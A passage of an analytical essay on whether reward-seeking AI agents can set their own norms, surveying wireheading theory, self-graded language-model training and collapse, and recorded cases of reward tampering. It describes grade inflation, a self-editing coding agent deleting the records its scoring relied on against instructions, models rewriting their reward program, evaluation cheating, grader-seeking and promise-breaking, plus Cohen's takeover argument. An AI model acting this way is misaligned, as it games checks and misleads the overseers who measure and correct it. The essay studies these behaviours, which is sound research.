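The reward-seeker's code meets the definition of a fixed stake in this special case. The agent can lose its code, and it can't prevent the loss by faking a high reward or deciding to value something else, so it has something it must get right. If it set its box to 1 and ignored a real threat, it would soon become a simpleton with a reward of 0.

The risk of destruction does not restore the agent's original goal, however. Suppose a reward-seeking chess program has a delusion box, and its owner will delete it if it loses too many games. The program has a reason to play well, but only as long as the owner can carry out the threat. If it could copy itself to a computer that the owner didn't control, it could stop playing chess and keep its faked reward.

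Survival isn't the reward-seeker's final aim either. If the simpleton left the box set to 1 instead of 0, the reward would keep arriving after the original code was gone, so step 3 of the equivalence would fail. The survival agent would still resist deletion, but the reward-seeker would have no reason to. The two agents should also respond differently to the simpleton gambit. A reward-seeker that has no delusion box and averages 0.6 per step should give up its ability to act in exchange for 1 per step forever, while a survival agent should refuse.

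A reward-seeker in the special case therefore cares about its code only because losing it would lower its reward. On the enactive account, by contrast, an organism must constantly renew itself to go on existing. The agent's code stays intact unless something interferes with it, and its reward depends on intact code because of how Ring and Orseau define the simpleton.

A more serious problem is that a survival agent cannot revise its norms. Its utility function is part of its code, so adopting a different one would count as failure, however good the new one was. Vulnerability pushes this agent toward the same rigidity as the realistic agent. Other mortal reward-seekers might be less rigid. The equivalence holds in a special case where the reward-seeker's only alternative is the simpleton, and one with a wider choice of programs might adopt a new program that earned just as much. Still, the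 example is evidence against the idea that giving a machine something to lose is enough to make it set its own norms.

### Why observation cannot settle the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even an intelligent agent can't learn from observation that its reward stands for something else. If people send a large reward because they are pleased with the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that. This counts against an obvious response to the delusion box, that an intelligent agent should realize the reward stands for something else.

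Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and a computer reads the number from the camera's image and gives it to an agent as reward. The agent could believe that its reward equals the number on the display, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera sees, which he calls the proximal model. Both models fit all past observations because the two numbers have always been the same.

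The agent can tell the two models apart by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, so it will reject the distal model. It then has a reason to control what the camera sees, whatever happens to the world.

In the interview, Cohen sets out the assumptions that lead to this result:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
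- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of gathering information.
- It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one before testing them.
- Experiments that would separate the models are cheap.

His more alarming prediction, that the agent would try to take over the world to protect its reward, also assumes that such a takeover is possible. Even a tiny increase in the probability of keeping a perfect reward would be worth pursuing, because the agent has no other use for its effort.

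Cohen doesn't think that the assumptions hold for every system. He has designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. He also thinks that an agent that only plays chess would probably violate the assumption about plausibility. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates a simulated game, and an agent that can only move pieces would find it hard to test the difference. The account of the delusion box leaves this out, since it assumes that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box. A narrow chess program might never consider that it could tamper with its reward, whereas an agent that has to understand cameras and computers to do its job already has most of the concepts it needs to consider this.

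An interviewer suggests training the agent on examples in which someone covers the camera and signals that the resulting reward doesn't count. Cohen replies that the agent can adjust the proximal model to fit these examples. It could believe that its reward equals the number the camera records unless someone presses the button that cancels rewards. Repeated corrections might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and he would like researchers to investigate this.

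Hear This Idea also raises a more basic objection, that systems trained with rewards may not want reward. An agent can learn from the paper experiment which number predicts its reward, but not that it should pursue that number. An agent that already cared about the state of the world could learn that the camera determines its reward and simply regard the camera as a faulty instrument. The conclusion of Cohen and colleagues therefore applies to agents that learn their goal from their observations, which is how they describe their idealized agent.

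The argument reveals a problem with using rewards to give such agents a norm. The designers may have a definite standard in mind, but the rewards fit at least two standards equally well. Any basis the agent has for choosing between them must come from somewhere else, such as its initial assumptions.

### Treating reward as evidence

Two remedies are meant to supply what the observations leave out. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes that an agent first use its observations and actions to build a model of its environment, and then calculate utility from the model. He compares this with judging that his dogs are reasonably happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see them. Since he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

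He supports the proposal with two worked examples but acknowledges that they don't prove it for a broad class of agents. Designers must also describe in advance what the agent should look for in its model, and the agent fails if nothing in the model matches the description. Everitt and Hutter find his case against wireheading convincing but consider this requirement a serious drawback. A goal such as making people happy is hard to specify by hand, especially when the agent is a neural network and its designers can't read its internal picture of the world.

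Their alternative is value reinforcement learning, in which reward is evidence about a utility function that the agent doesn't know. In the chess example, a judge has the true utility function and sends a reward after looking at the board. The agent begins with a probability for each of several candidate functions and uses the reward to update those probabilities.

This isn't enough by itself, because the agent can falsify the evidence. Everitt and Hutter give an example with two outcomes, a neutral position and a loss for the agent, and two candidate functions:

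| Candidate | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and alter its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only u₂ gives a loss the value 1, so the agent will then be certain that u₂ is the true function. This plan is therefore worth 1 to the agent, compared with 0 for the neutral position. By altering its sensor, the agent makes an easier standard look correct. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, this agent values any action at the reward it expects to observe, so it has as much incentive to wirehead as an ordinary reward-seeker.

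Their constraint uses two predictions the agent makes about reward. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, including the effects of any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function gives state s the value r, according to the agent's current beliefs about the candidate utility functions. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions are equal for every state the action might lead to.

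The plan to lose and fake the reward fails this test. The agent is certain to observe a reward of 1, so B is 1, but only u₂ gives a loss that value, so C is 1/3. Among the actions that pass, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of an action a simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum covers every state s and every candidate u. The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by inflating it. Losing is now worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

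The constraint forbids actions that the agent expects to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, but the agent can still learn, because the reward it receives can change those beliefs a great deal. Everitt and Hutter compare the agent to someone who wonders whether there is milk in the fridge and who should change their estimate after seeing the milk, but not after deciding to look.

They also tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four treatments of the reward signal. An ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state where the signal was stuck at its maximum of 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the new agent to states with an accurate signal.

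The result is narrow, and Everitt and Hutter call it a "tentative starting point". Their theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the signal is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in a realistic system. Some forms of tampering pass the test, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the chess example. The agent has no incentive to tamper in these ways, but it might do so by accident, and someone else could still tamper with its reward.

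Later work suggests that going from one action to many is difficult. According to *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), an agent that learns its reward function while maximizing it has an incentive to manipulate the person who gives it feedback, if it can, because doing so changes what it learns. The constraint is meant to remove this incentive, but the theorem doesn't establish that it would do so over a long series of interactions.

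The problem that Cohen and colleagues raise also arises in choosing the candidate functions. Suppose one candidate gives each state the value that the sensor reports in it. This candidate agrees with the judge's true function whenever the sensor is accurate, so experience with an accurate sensor can never provide evidence against it. If the agent were certain of this candidate from the start, B and C would agree even when the sensor was stuck at 1, and the constraint would permit wireheading. The remedy therefore relies on designers to exclude such a candidate or make it improbable.

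Value reinforcement learning prevents the agent from choosing an easy standard by preventing it from choosing any standard, so it also rules out self-legislation. The agent treats its standard as a fact about the judge, which it can discover but must not influence. An agent that set its own norms would have to influence them, since its decision to adopt a norm would be part of what made the norm apply.

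## Experiments in which language models are rewarded by their own judgement

Several groups of researchers have reversed the arrangement in value reinforcement learning by rewarding a language model according to its own judgement of its answers. Nothing stops that judgement from becoming as lenient as possible, so these experiments come closest to a practical test of step 2, the claim that an agent free to revise its standard does best by adopting a trivial one.

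### A model that grades itself

Africa and Ting combine a short proof with a training experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* For an agent whose reward lies between 0 and 1, the proof assumes that a manipulating action is available at every step and always earns a reward of 1, and that honest work earns an average reward of at most r, which is less than 1.

An agent that manipulates its reward at every step gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). Suppose it works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best. It gets at most r for the first step and at most γ/(1 − γ) for all the later ones. The honest step therefore costs it at least

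1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

If honest work yields a reward of at most 0.2, one step of it loses at least 0.8 compared with manipulation. If honest work yields 0.95, the guaranteed loss is only 0.05, but manipulation still yields more reward. The result holds for every value of the discount factor γ, so even an agent that ignored the future would manipulate its reward.

Africa and Ting apply this to a language model that writes an answer and then grades it between 0 and 1. If the grade is the reward, giving a grade of 1 is the manipulating action, and it earns the same reward whether the answer is excellent or nonsense. This is input tampering, because the rule "reward equals grade" never changes and the model controls only its input. "Tampering" is a strong word for it, though, since the designers gave the model that control.

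For the experiment, Africa and Ting used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each task had three versions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What is its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
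| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round, the training algorithm made the output more probable if its reward was above a running average of earlier rewards, and less probable if it was below. In the two conditions with self-grading, the algorithm adjusted the probabilities of both the answer and the grade.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition. The model received the same prompts in both conditions, so Africa and Ting attribute the difference of 0.37 to the model's control over the reward.

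The figure of 0.55 needs more caution because "accuracy" on summarisation means a ROUGE score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly, so 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five was right. If the Honest model also scored about 0.20, the average grade it gave itself was about 0.75. The model may be overconfident, as Africa and Ting conclude, or it may be using a more generous scale than ROUGE. The comparison between conditions is safer because both use the same scale.

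Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition it was close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage manipulation because the expected reward for honest work is lower. A simpler possible explanation for the difference between tasks is that no grade can exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A summariser with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate its grades by up to 0.95, whereas a model that classifies most reviews correctly has little room to do so.

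Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic in the Selfgrade condition while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. That seems doubtful, because a correct answer earned nothing in this condition unless it led to a higher grade. Mistral may have been able to do single-digit arithmetic before it was trained on its own grades, and kept that ability through the training.

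The experiment's scale and simplicity also limit what it can establish. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly, and that writing down a high number is a very simple form of manipulation.

### Selection without choice

These results match the lemma, but they don't show a model choosing an easy standard. The designers decided that the grade would be the reward, and the training algorithm then made high grades more probable. The model doesn't need to compare a strict standard with a lenient one for this to happen, or even to represent that its grade affects its reward. If the same algorithm adjusted the settings of a random-number generator with outputs between 0 and 1, and used each output as the reward, the generator would also end up producing numbers close to 1.

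Unlike the hedonistic agent in the proofs, a trained model can therefore end up with near-perfect scores without comparing the futures that different standards would bring. (Whether training also gives models a desire for reward is a separate question, on which records of their behaviour are better evidence.)

The Honest condition also doesn't show what a model does when it tries to hold itself to a demanding standard. The model's reward depended only on the external score, so grading itself accurately earned nothing extra. "Honest" refers to how the designers calculated the reward, and nothing in the condition trained the model to be honest.

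Africa and Ting describe a case that would come closer to choice. A model that understood its situation might realise that people use its grades to decide whether to deploy it or what to train it on next. It could then inflate the grades deliberately, even if they had no effect on its reward. But this experiment couldn't detect such a motive, and the model would still be serving a goal it already had instead of giving itself a new one.

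### Majority votes and confidence

Other researchers have used subtler forms of self-judgement, mostly because correct answers are expensive to collect and may be unavailable for problems that people can't solve. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model write 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it. The reward included no other check on correctness.

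At first this worked surprisingly well. The model's peak accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on was roughly double its accuracy before training. On two of the three training sets, its best results were about as good as those of a model trained with correct answers. On the third, a difficult set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, its accuracy initially rose just as fast, but it peaked after 400 to 600 training steps at about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed.

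The reward for agreement jumped just as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. They point out that this is an optimal way to earn the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

The standard doesn't become strictly trivial, because a solution with a different answer would still fail, but the model no longer produces such solutions. This resembles the hedonistic chess player that plans careless moves and adopts a rule that rewards exactly those moves. The majority vote leads to this gradually, because each change to the model also changes the answer that counts as correct.

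Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded confidence instead of agreement. A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their measure, called self-certainty, is the average distance between these probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. The model gets a higher reward when it is surer of what to write next. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with these results:

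| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Reasoning about code (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The model trained on confidence did slightly worse at mathematics than the one trained on correct answers, but better at code, which neither was trained on. Zhao and colleagues observed that the confidence-trained model wrote longer explanations and often reasoned in words before writing a program. They suggest that rewarding confidence encourages reasoning that the model itself can follow more easily.

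Rewarding models for confidence and agreement improved their accuracy on new problems, which shouldn't have happened if confidence and agreement were unrelated to correctness. A model's judgement of its own work can therefore help indicate whether that work is correct, at least early in training.

### Why the gains turn into losses

Later studies trained for longer or used a wider range of models. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards that a model can calculate from its own outputs. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Changing the training settings altered when accuracy fell, but it fell under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

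The form of the collapse depended on the reward. When He and colleagues rewarded the model for the probability of a whole answer, its answers became very short, because multiplying fewer probabilities gives a larger product. When they rewarded low average uncertainty, the model repeated itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Something similar happens with less clear-cut tasks, such as writing stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models rewarded by their own verdicts inserted stray non-English tokens into their stories.

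Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found even less lasting benefit. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried, and majority voting helped only models with extra training in mathematics. The stable training that Zhao and colleagues reported may therefore depend on the model and the length of training.

He and colleagues explain the pattern with a proof about majority voting. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a problem. During training, a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving away from its previous behaviour. If training continued with the same reward until it had nothing left to gain, the new probability would be

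p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The update would multiply the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). If that answer's probability p is 0.4 and β is 1, three such updates would raise p to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real updates move p in the same direction, but less far. As long as the most common answer stays the same, p approaches 1 whether or not that answer is right.

Training a language model with its own certainty as the reward mostly strengthens opinions it already has, which helps if those opinions are usually right. In one experiment, researchers trained a model this way on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training made the model more certain without changing whether its preferred answer was right. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

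This doesn't explain why a model ends up giving one answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. In Ding's simplest model, each of N problems has two possible answers, and the preference between them on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem and λ is the strength of that shared effect. For example, v could be a general bias toward short answers. Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, so when there are more problems, the model converges more slowly on an answer to each one. But v receives a signal from every problem, and its growth rate doesn't depend on N.

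The result is a race. If the model becomes certain about individual problems first, the shared bias can no longer change its answers. If the shared bias grows large enough first, it overrides the individual preferences, and every problem gets the same answer. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when

λ²N·ln(F*/F(a)) ≈ 2.6

where F(a) is the average push toward the preferred answer at the start of training and F* is the largest value this push can reach. If the model samples three answers per problem and gives its preferred answer 62% of the time at the start, the logarithm is about 0.51. Collapse would then begin at about 500 problems if λ is 0.1, but at about 125 if λ is 0.2. These values of λ are only illustrations.

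The theory fits a finding by He and colleagues that had been hard to explain. They trained a model for the same number of steps on problem sets of different sizes. It remained stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It never collapsed when Ding removed the shared effect, but collapsed again once the effect was restored. The theory predicted less well which individual runs would collapse, partly because the connections between problems changed during training.

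In Ding's account, the same answer spreads across problems because the model uses the same parameters for all of them, and this can start from random noise in the sampling. That weakens the case for describing the collapse as a decision to take the easier option.

### What keeps the judgement honest

Some methods delay or prevent the collapse, and they help to show what is missing when a model's own judgement is the only standard. The simplest is to stop training before the collapse begins. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several test sets, so correct answers to 1% of the training problems were enough to show when to stop. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when they identified the easy problems without correct answers, by how often the model's answers agreed with each other.

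In another experiment, they collected the majority answers before training and never updated them. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as with changing answers. But Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result when they used an unchanging copy of the original model as the judge, scoring the confidence of each answer. After about 100 steps, the model being trained had learned to raise its score by adding an already solved second problem to the end of its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. In the same test, training remained stable with a judge that changed along with the model.

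These results are compatible because a fixed answer differs from a fixed judge. If the stored answer to a problem is 12, the model can earn the reward only by answering 12, whatever else it writes. A fixed judge has to evaluate all of the model's text, so training can produce text that the judge overrates. Keeping part of the process fixed is therefore not enough, because the model must also have no way to influence the verdict except by doing what the verdict is supposed to measure.

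A separate judge can fail for the same reason. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model scored answers against a list of criteria. The model in training increasingly claimed to have met the criteria, even when it had left out the explanation the question asked for, and the judge could still give these answers high scores. The researchers had to regrade the suspicious answers with instructions not to give credit for the claims alone.

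Small training sets are also safer, but they don't make the model's judgement more accurate. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. The model became more consistent and did almost perfectly by its own standard, but after about 100 steps its majority answers never matched the correct ones, which were the designers' standard. Its accuracy on other problems still improved. With so few training problems, the model may have memorised its mistakes without changing its general behaviour much.

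A model's earlier training also matters. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting didn't improve the ordinary instruction-following version of a small Llama model. It helped after they trained the underlying model on worked examples with explicit reasoning, and the gains were larger when they first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. This training made the model's reasoning more likely to support its answers, and although the model still judged itself, its judgements were more accurate from the start.

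The most interesting exception is an experiment by He and colleagues in which a model was rewarded according to its own verdicts on its solutions to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Countdown solutions are hard to find but easy to check. After about 200 training steps, the verdicts became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. The share of puzzles the model actually solved rose throughout.

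This is evidence that a model's standard need not become empty when nobody else enforces it. Nobody corrected the verdicts during training, but each was still right or wrong as a matter of arithmetic, and the model could usually tell which. The result may depend on how the model was trained. In Africa and Ting's experiment, the algorithm directly reinforced the text of the grade, so the model could learn to write "1" after anything. If training reinforces only the proposed solution, the model has to produce one that its own check will accept, and the easiest way to do that may be to solve the problem correctly.

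He and colleagues also tested two ways of asking the model to check its work. The original version of the model succeeded with only one, whereas a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. The experiment shows that self-judgement can remain useful on a task with an easy check, but it leaves open whether the same is true of summaries or stories, where the model has no comparable way to find out whether it is right.

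*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes several newer safeguards, including TTRL-Guard, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over. It concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward dependent on the model's own answers.

### A learned reward under a fixed outer measure

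A system can also change its reward without losing its standard if something else determines which changes are kept. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), an agent learns a task from an "intrinsic" reward function, which belongs to the learning system rather than the task. An outer learning process adjusts both this function and one that estimates how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. The goal of these adjustments is to make the agent succeed at its tasks.

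On new variations of the tasks, agents trained with the learned functions consistently succeeded more often than agents trained with detailed rewards designed by people. Those detailed rewards were available while the learned functions were being developed, but only occasional signals of success were available in the final tests. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward function alone, because the agents used both learned functions.

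If the inner reward had become trivial, such as 1 for every action, it would have given the agent no information about which actions to repeat. The agent would probably have failed at its tasks, and the outer process would then have favoured a different reward function. An earlier paper, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), uses a similar arrangement, in which the outer process adjusts the inner reward according to the external reward an agent collects over its lifetime.

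This is a problem for step 5, because the outer measure prevents the inner standard from becoming trivial even though the agent has no fixed stake. A low success rate leads to changes in the reward function but doesn't threaten the agent's existence. The stored majority answers and the arithmetic of Countdown also keep a standard demanding without putting the model at risk.

A defender of step 5 can point out that the designers chose the outer measure of success before training began, and that neither the inner agent nor the outer process could alter it. The inner agent doesn't choose its reward function either, since the outer process supplies it. To set its own norms in this arrangement, an agent would need some control over the outer measure, and it would then need a reason not to replace that measure with one it couldn't fail.

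## Recorded cases of AI systems interfering with their scoring

In the self-grading experiments, designers let a model's own judgment decide its reward. Researchers have also recorded systems interfering with scores that nobody meant them to control. These systems faced a demanding standard and found a way to avoid meeting it.

### A heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

An early case comes from EURISKO, a program that Lenat (1983) describes. It searched for new ideas in areas such as number theory, chip design and a naval war game, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try a more general version of it". EURISKO treated its heuristics as concepts like any others, so it could also invent and test new ones.

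Each concept in EURISKO had a rating called Worth. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* gives the example of a weapon in the war game whose Worth fell from 500 to 100, while more useful weapons rose toward a maximum of 1000. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO invented, H59, quickly neared the maximum. Lenat couldn't see what it was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture, H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers.

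This was input tampering, because H59 gave the rating system false information without changing the system itself. H59 was only a rule, with no representation of itself or its future, so it didn't want credit. EURISKO tried many heuristics and rated them by their apparent success, so the rating of one that happened to claim credit would rise.

Lenat found the problem hard to fix because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually protected a small part of the code so that the rest couldn't modify it. This matters for step 5 because locked code, rather than a fixed stake, kept the ratings meaningful. But Lenat decided what to lock, so the fix preserved his standard.

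Another bug had nearly the opposite effect. During an experiment that Lenat calls "daring but ill-advised", EURISKO produced a heuristic saying that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that EURISKO removed. A program that can revise its rules may therefore arrive at a rule strict enough to require its own removal. This is only weak evidence against step 2, though, because EURISKO found the rule by chance and never compared it with an easier one.

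### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is useful, which is impractical for most real systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, a program built around a fixed language model. The agent edits its own code to create a new version, which the system tests on programming tasks. Versions that can still edit code join an archive, from which the system picks the parents of later versions. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on one benchmark, compared with 20% for the original.

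Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a software tool without having run the tool. They scored each version of the agent from 0 to 2, depending on whether the fault appeared and whether the model really used its tools. One version reduced the fault without tampering and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage but still had the fault. It had removed records that the scoring function relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone.

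The agent may not have intended to evade the check. In its code comments, it described the change as a more structured way to keep the same records, and Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring function from it. But they report that agents gamed the measure more often when the function was visible, which suggests that some cases were not accidents.

The system chooses parents roughly in proportion to their scores, so a version that fakes a perfect score is likely to have more descendants than one with a genuine, lower score and the same number of existing offspring. Versions can rewrite their own methods, but they cannot change how the system chooses parents, maintains the archive, or defines success.

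### Models with access to their reward program

EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine falsified the inputs to their scoring functions. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a language model would rewrite the scoring function itself. The researchers trained models on a series of tasks with flawed rewards. Early tasks rewarded flattery, and later ones rewarded falsely recording work as complete. The researchers then gave the models an unfamiliar task with access to a copy of their reward program.

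Some models rewrote the program without being trained to, but in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The study is therefore evidence that training on lesser forms of gaming can occasionally lead models to rewrite their objective, but it gives little support to the idea that a model will take an easy standard whenever one is available. The low rate doesn't show that the models preferred a demanding standard either, since they may seldom have considered changing it.

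Later studies found that learning to cheat for reward can affect a model's behavior beyond scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models that had learned to cheat also behaved worse on unfamiliar prompts. Special instructions during training reduced the problem but could still lead to undesirable behavior.

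### A model whose cheating spoiled its measurement

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model obtained hidden information about the expected answer.

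The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how METR counted the same attempts.

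Immediate reinforcement could explain the inflated grades in the self-grading experiments, but it can't explain the cheating METR found, because METR was testing a finished model that received no further reward for good scores. The model may have acquired the tendency to cheat in earlier training, but METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often it cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions.

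### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against thinking of systems trained by reinforcement learning as valuing high scores for their own sake, though the systems described here may look like early versions of the hedonistic agent, which does. He expects reward to shape a system's behavior without becoming its main goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward.

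In one of Turner's examples, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens whatever led the AI to put the trash away, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. If the AI later learns about the button, it has no obvious reason to press it. Its decisions already depend on thoughts about trash, and pressing the button would train it to press the button again instead of cleaning up. The realistic agent reasons in much the same way, but it starts with its goal, whereas Turner's AI acquires one through training.

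Turner argues that selecting systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that seeks red objects will then do as well as one that seeks reward. He also points out that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without making them pursue genetic fitness as a goal.

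Turner limits his argument to a common family of training methods called policy gradients. According to the online question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has disagreed with him, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and that an agent could come to do so if training reinforced thoughts about reward.

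The last concession is especially relevant to language models, which have usually read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022, Turner hadn't analyzed how this knowledge would affect his argument. He has since acknowledged that it makes reward-seeking more likely, but he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

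### Evidence from a training run

Two studies from 2026 examined a training run for OpenAI's o3 before it received any safety training. One of them, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), examined the reasoning the model wrote before acting. As training continued, the model more often considered how someone might be scoring or monitoring it. In one test, this became more common even though the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched for a grader more often.

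A model can think about a grader without trying to please it. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell from the model's reasoning why it misbehaved when it did. The model also used words such as "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably, so a statement that it wanted reward might only have meant that it wanted to do well.

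Højmark and colleagues used a method that doesn't rely on what the model writes about its motives. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other learned that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task done. Both then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The experiment used an early and a late version of o3, with these results:

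| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before reading the documents, so the larger change was toward honesty. This happened even though the model had learned that its developer's leadership wanted the opposite. The model's good behavior seems to have depended on its belief about the grader.

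The researchers found a similar trend when the disagreement was about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The late version of o3 sided with the grader more strongly than the early version did, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that training simply made the model more responsive to any stated preference.

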